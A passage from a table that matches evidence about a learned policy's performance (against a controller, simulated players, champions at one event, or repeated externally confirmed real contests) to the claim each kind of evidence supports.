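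| The policy beats the controller now in use, in enough trials on the real machine | "The policy works better than the present controller on this machine, in the conditions tested." |
| The policy beats the best lap of every player in a large event, with the same simulated car and track | "The policy beat the best of these players at this game." |
| The policy beats champions in a few real races at one event | "The policy beat these champions at this event." |
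| The policy repeatedly beats the best available humans in real contests on several courses, with similar information, equal attempts and time for both sides to prepare, and an outside team confirms the result | "The policy exceeds the best humans at the real task." |
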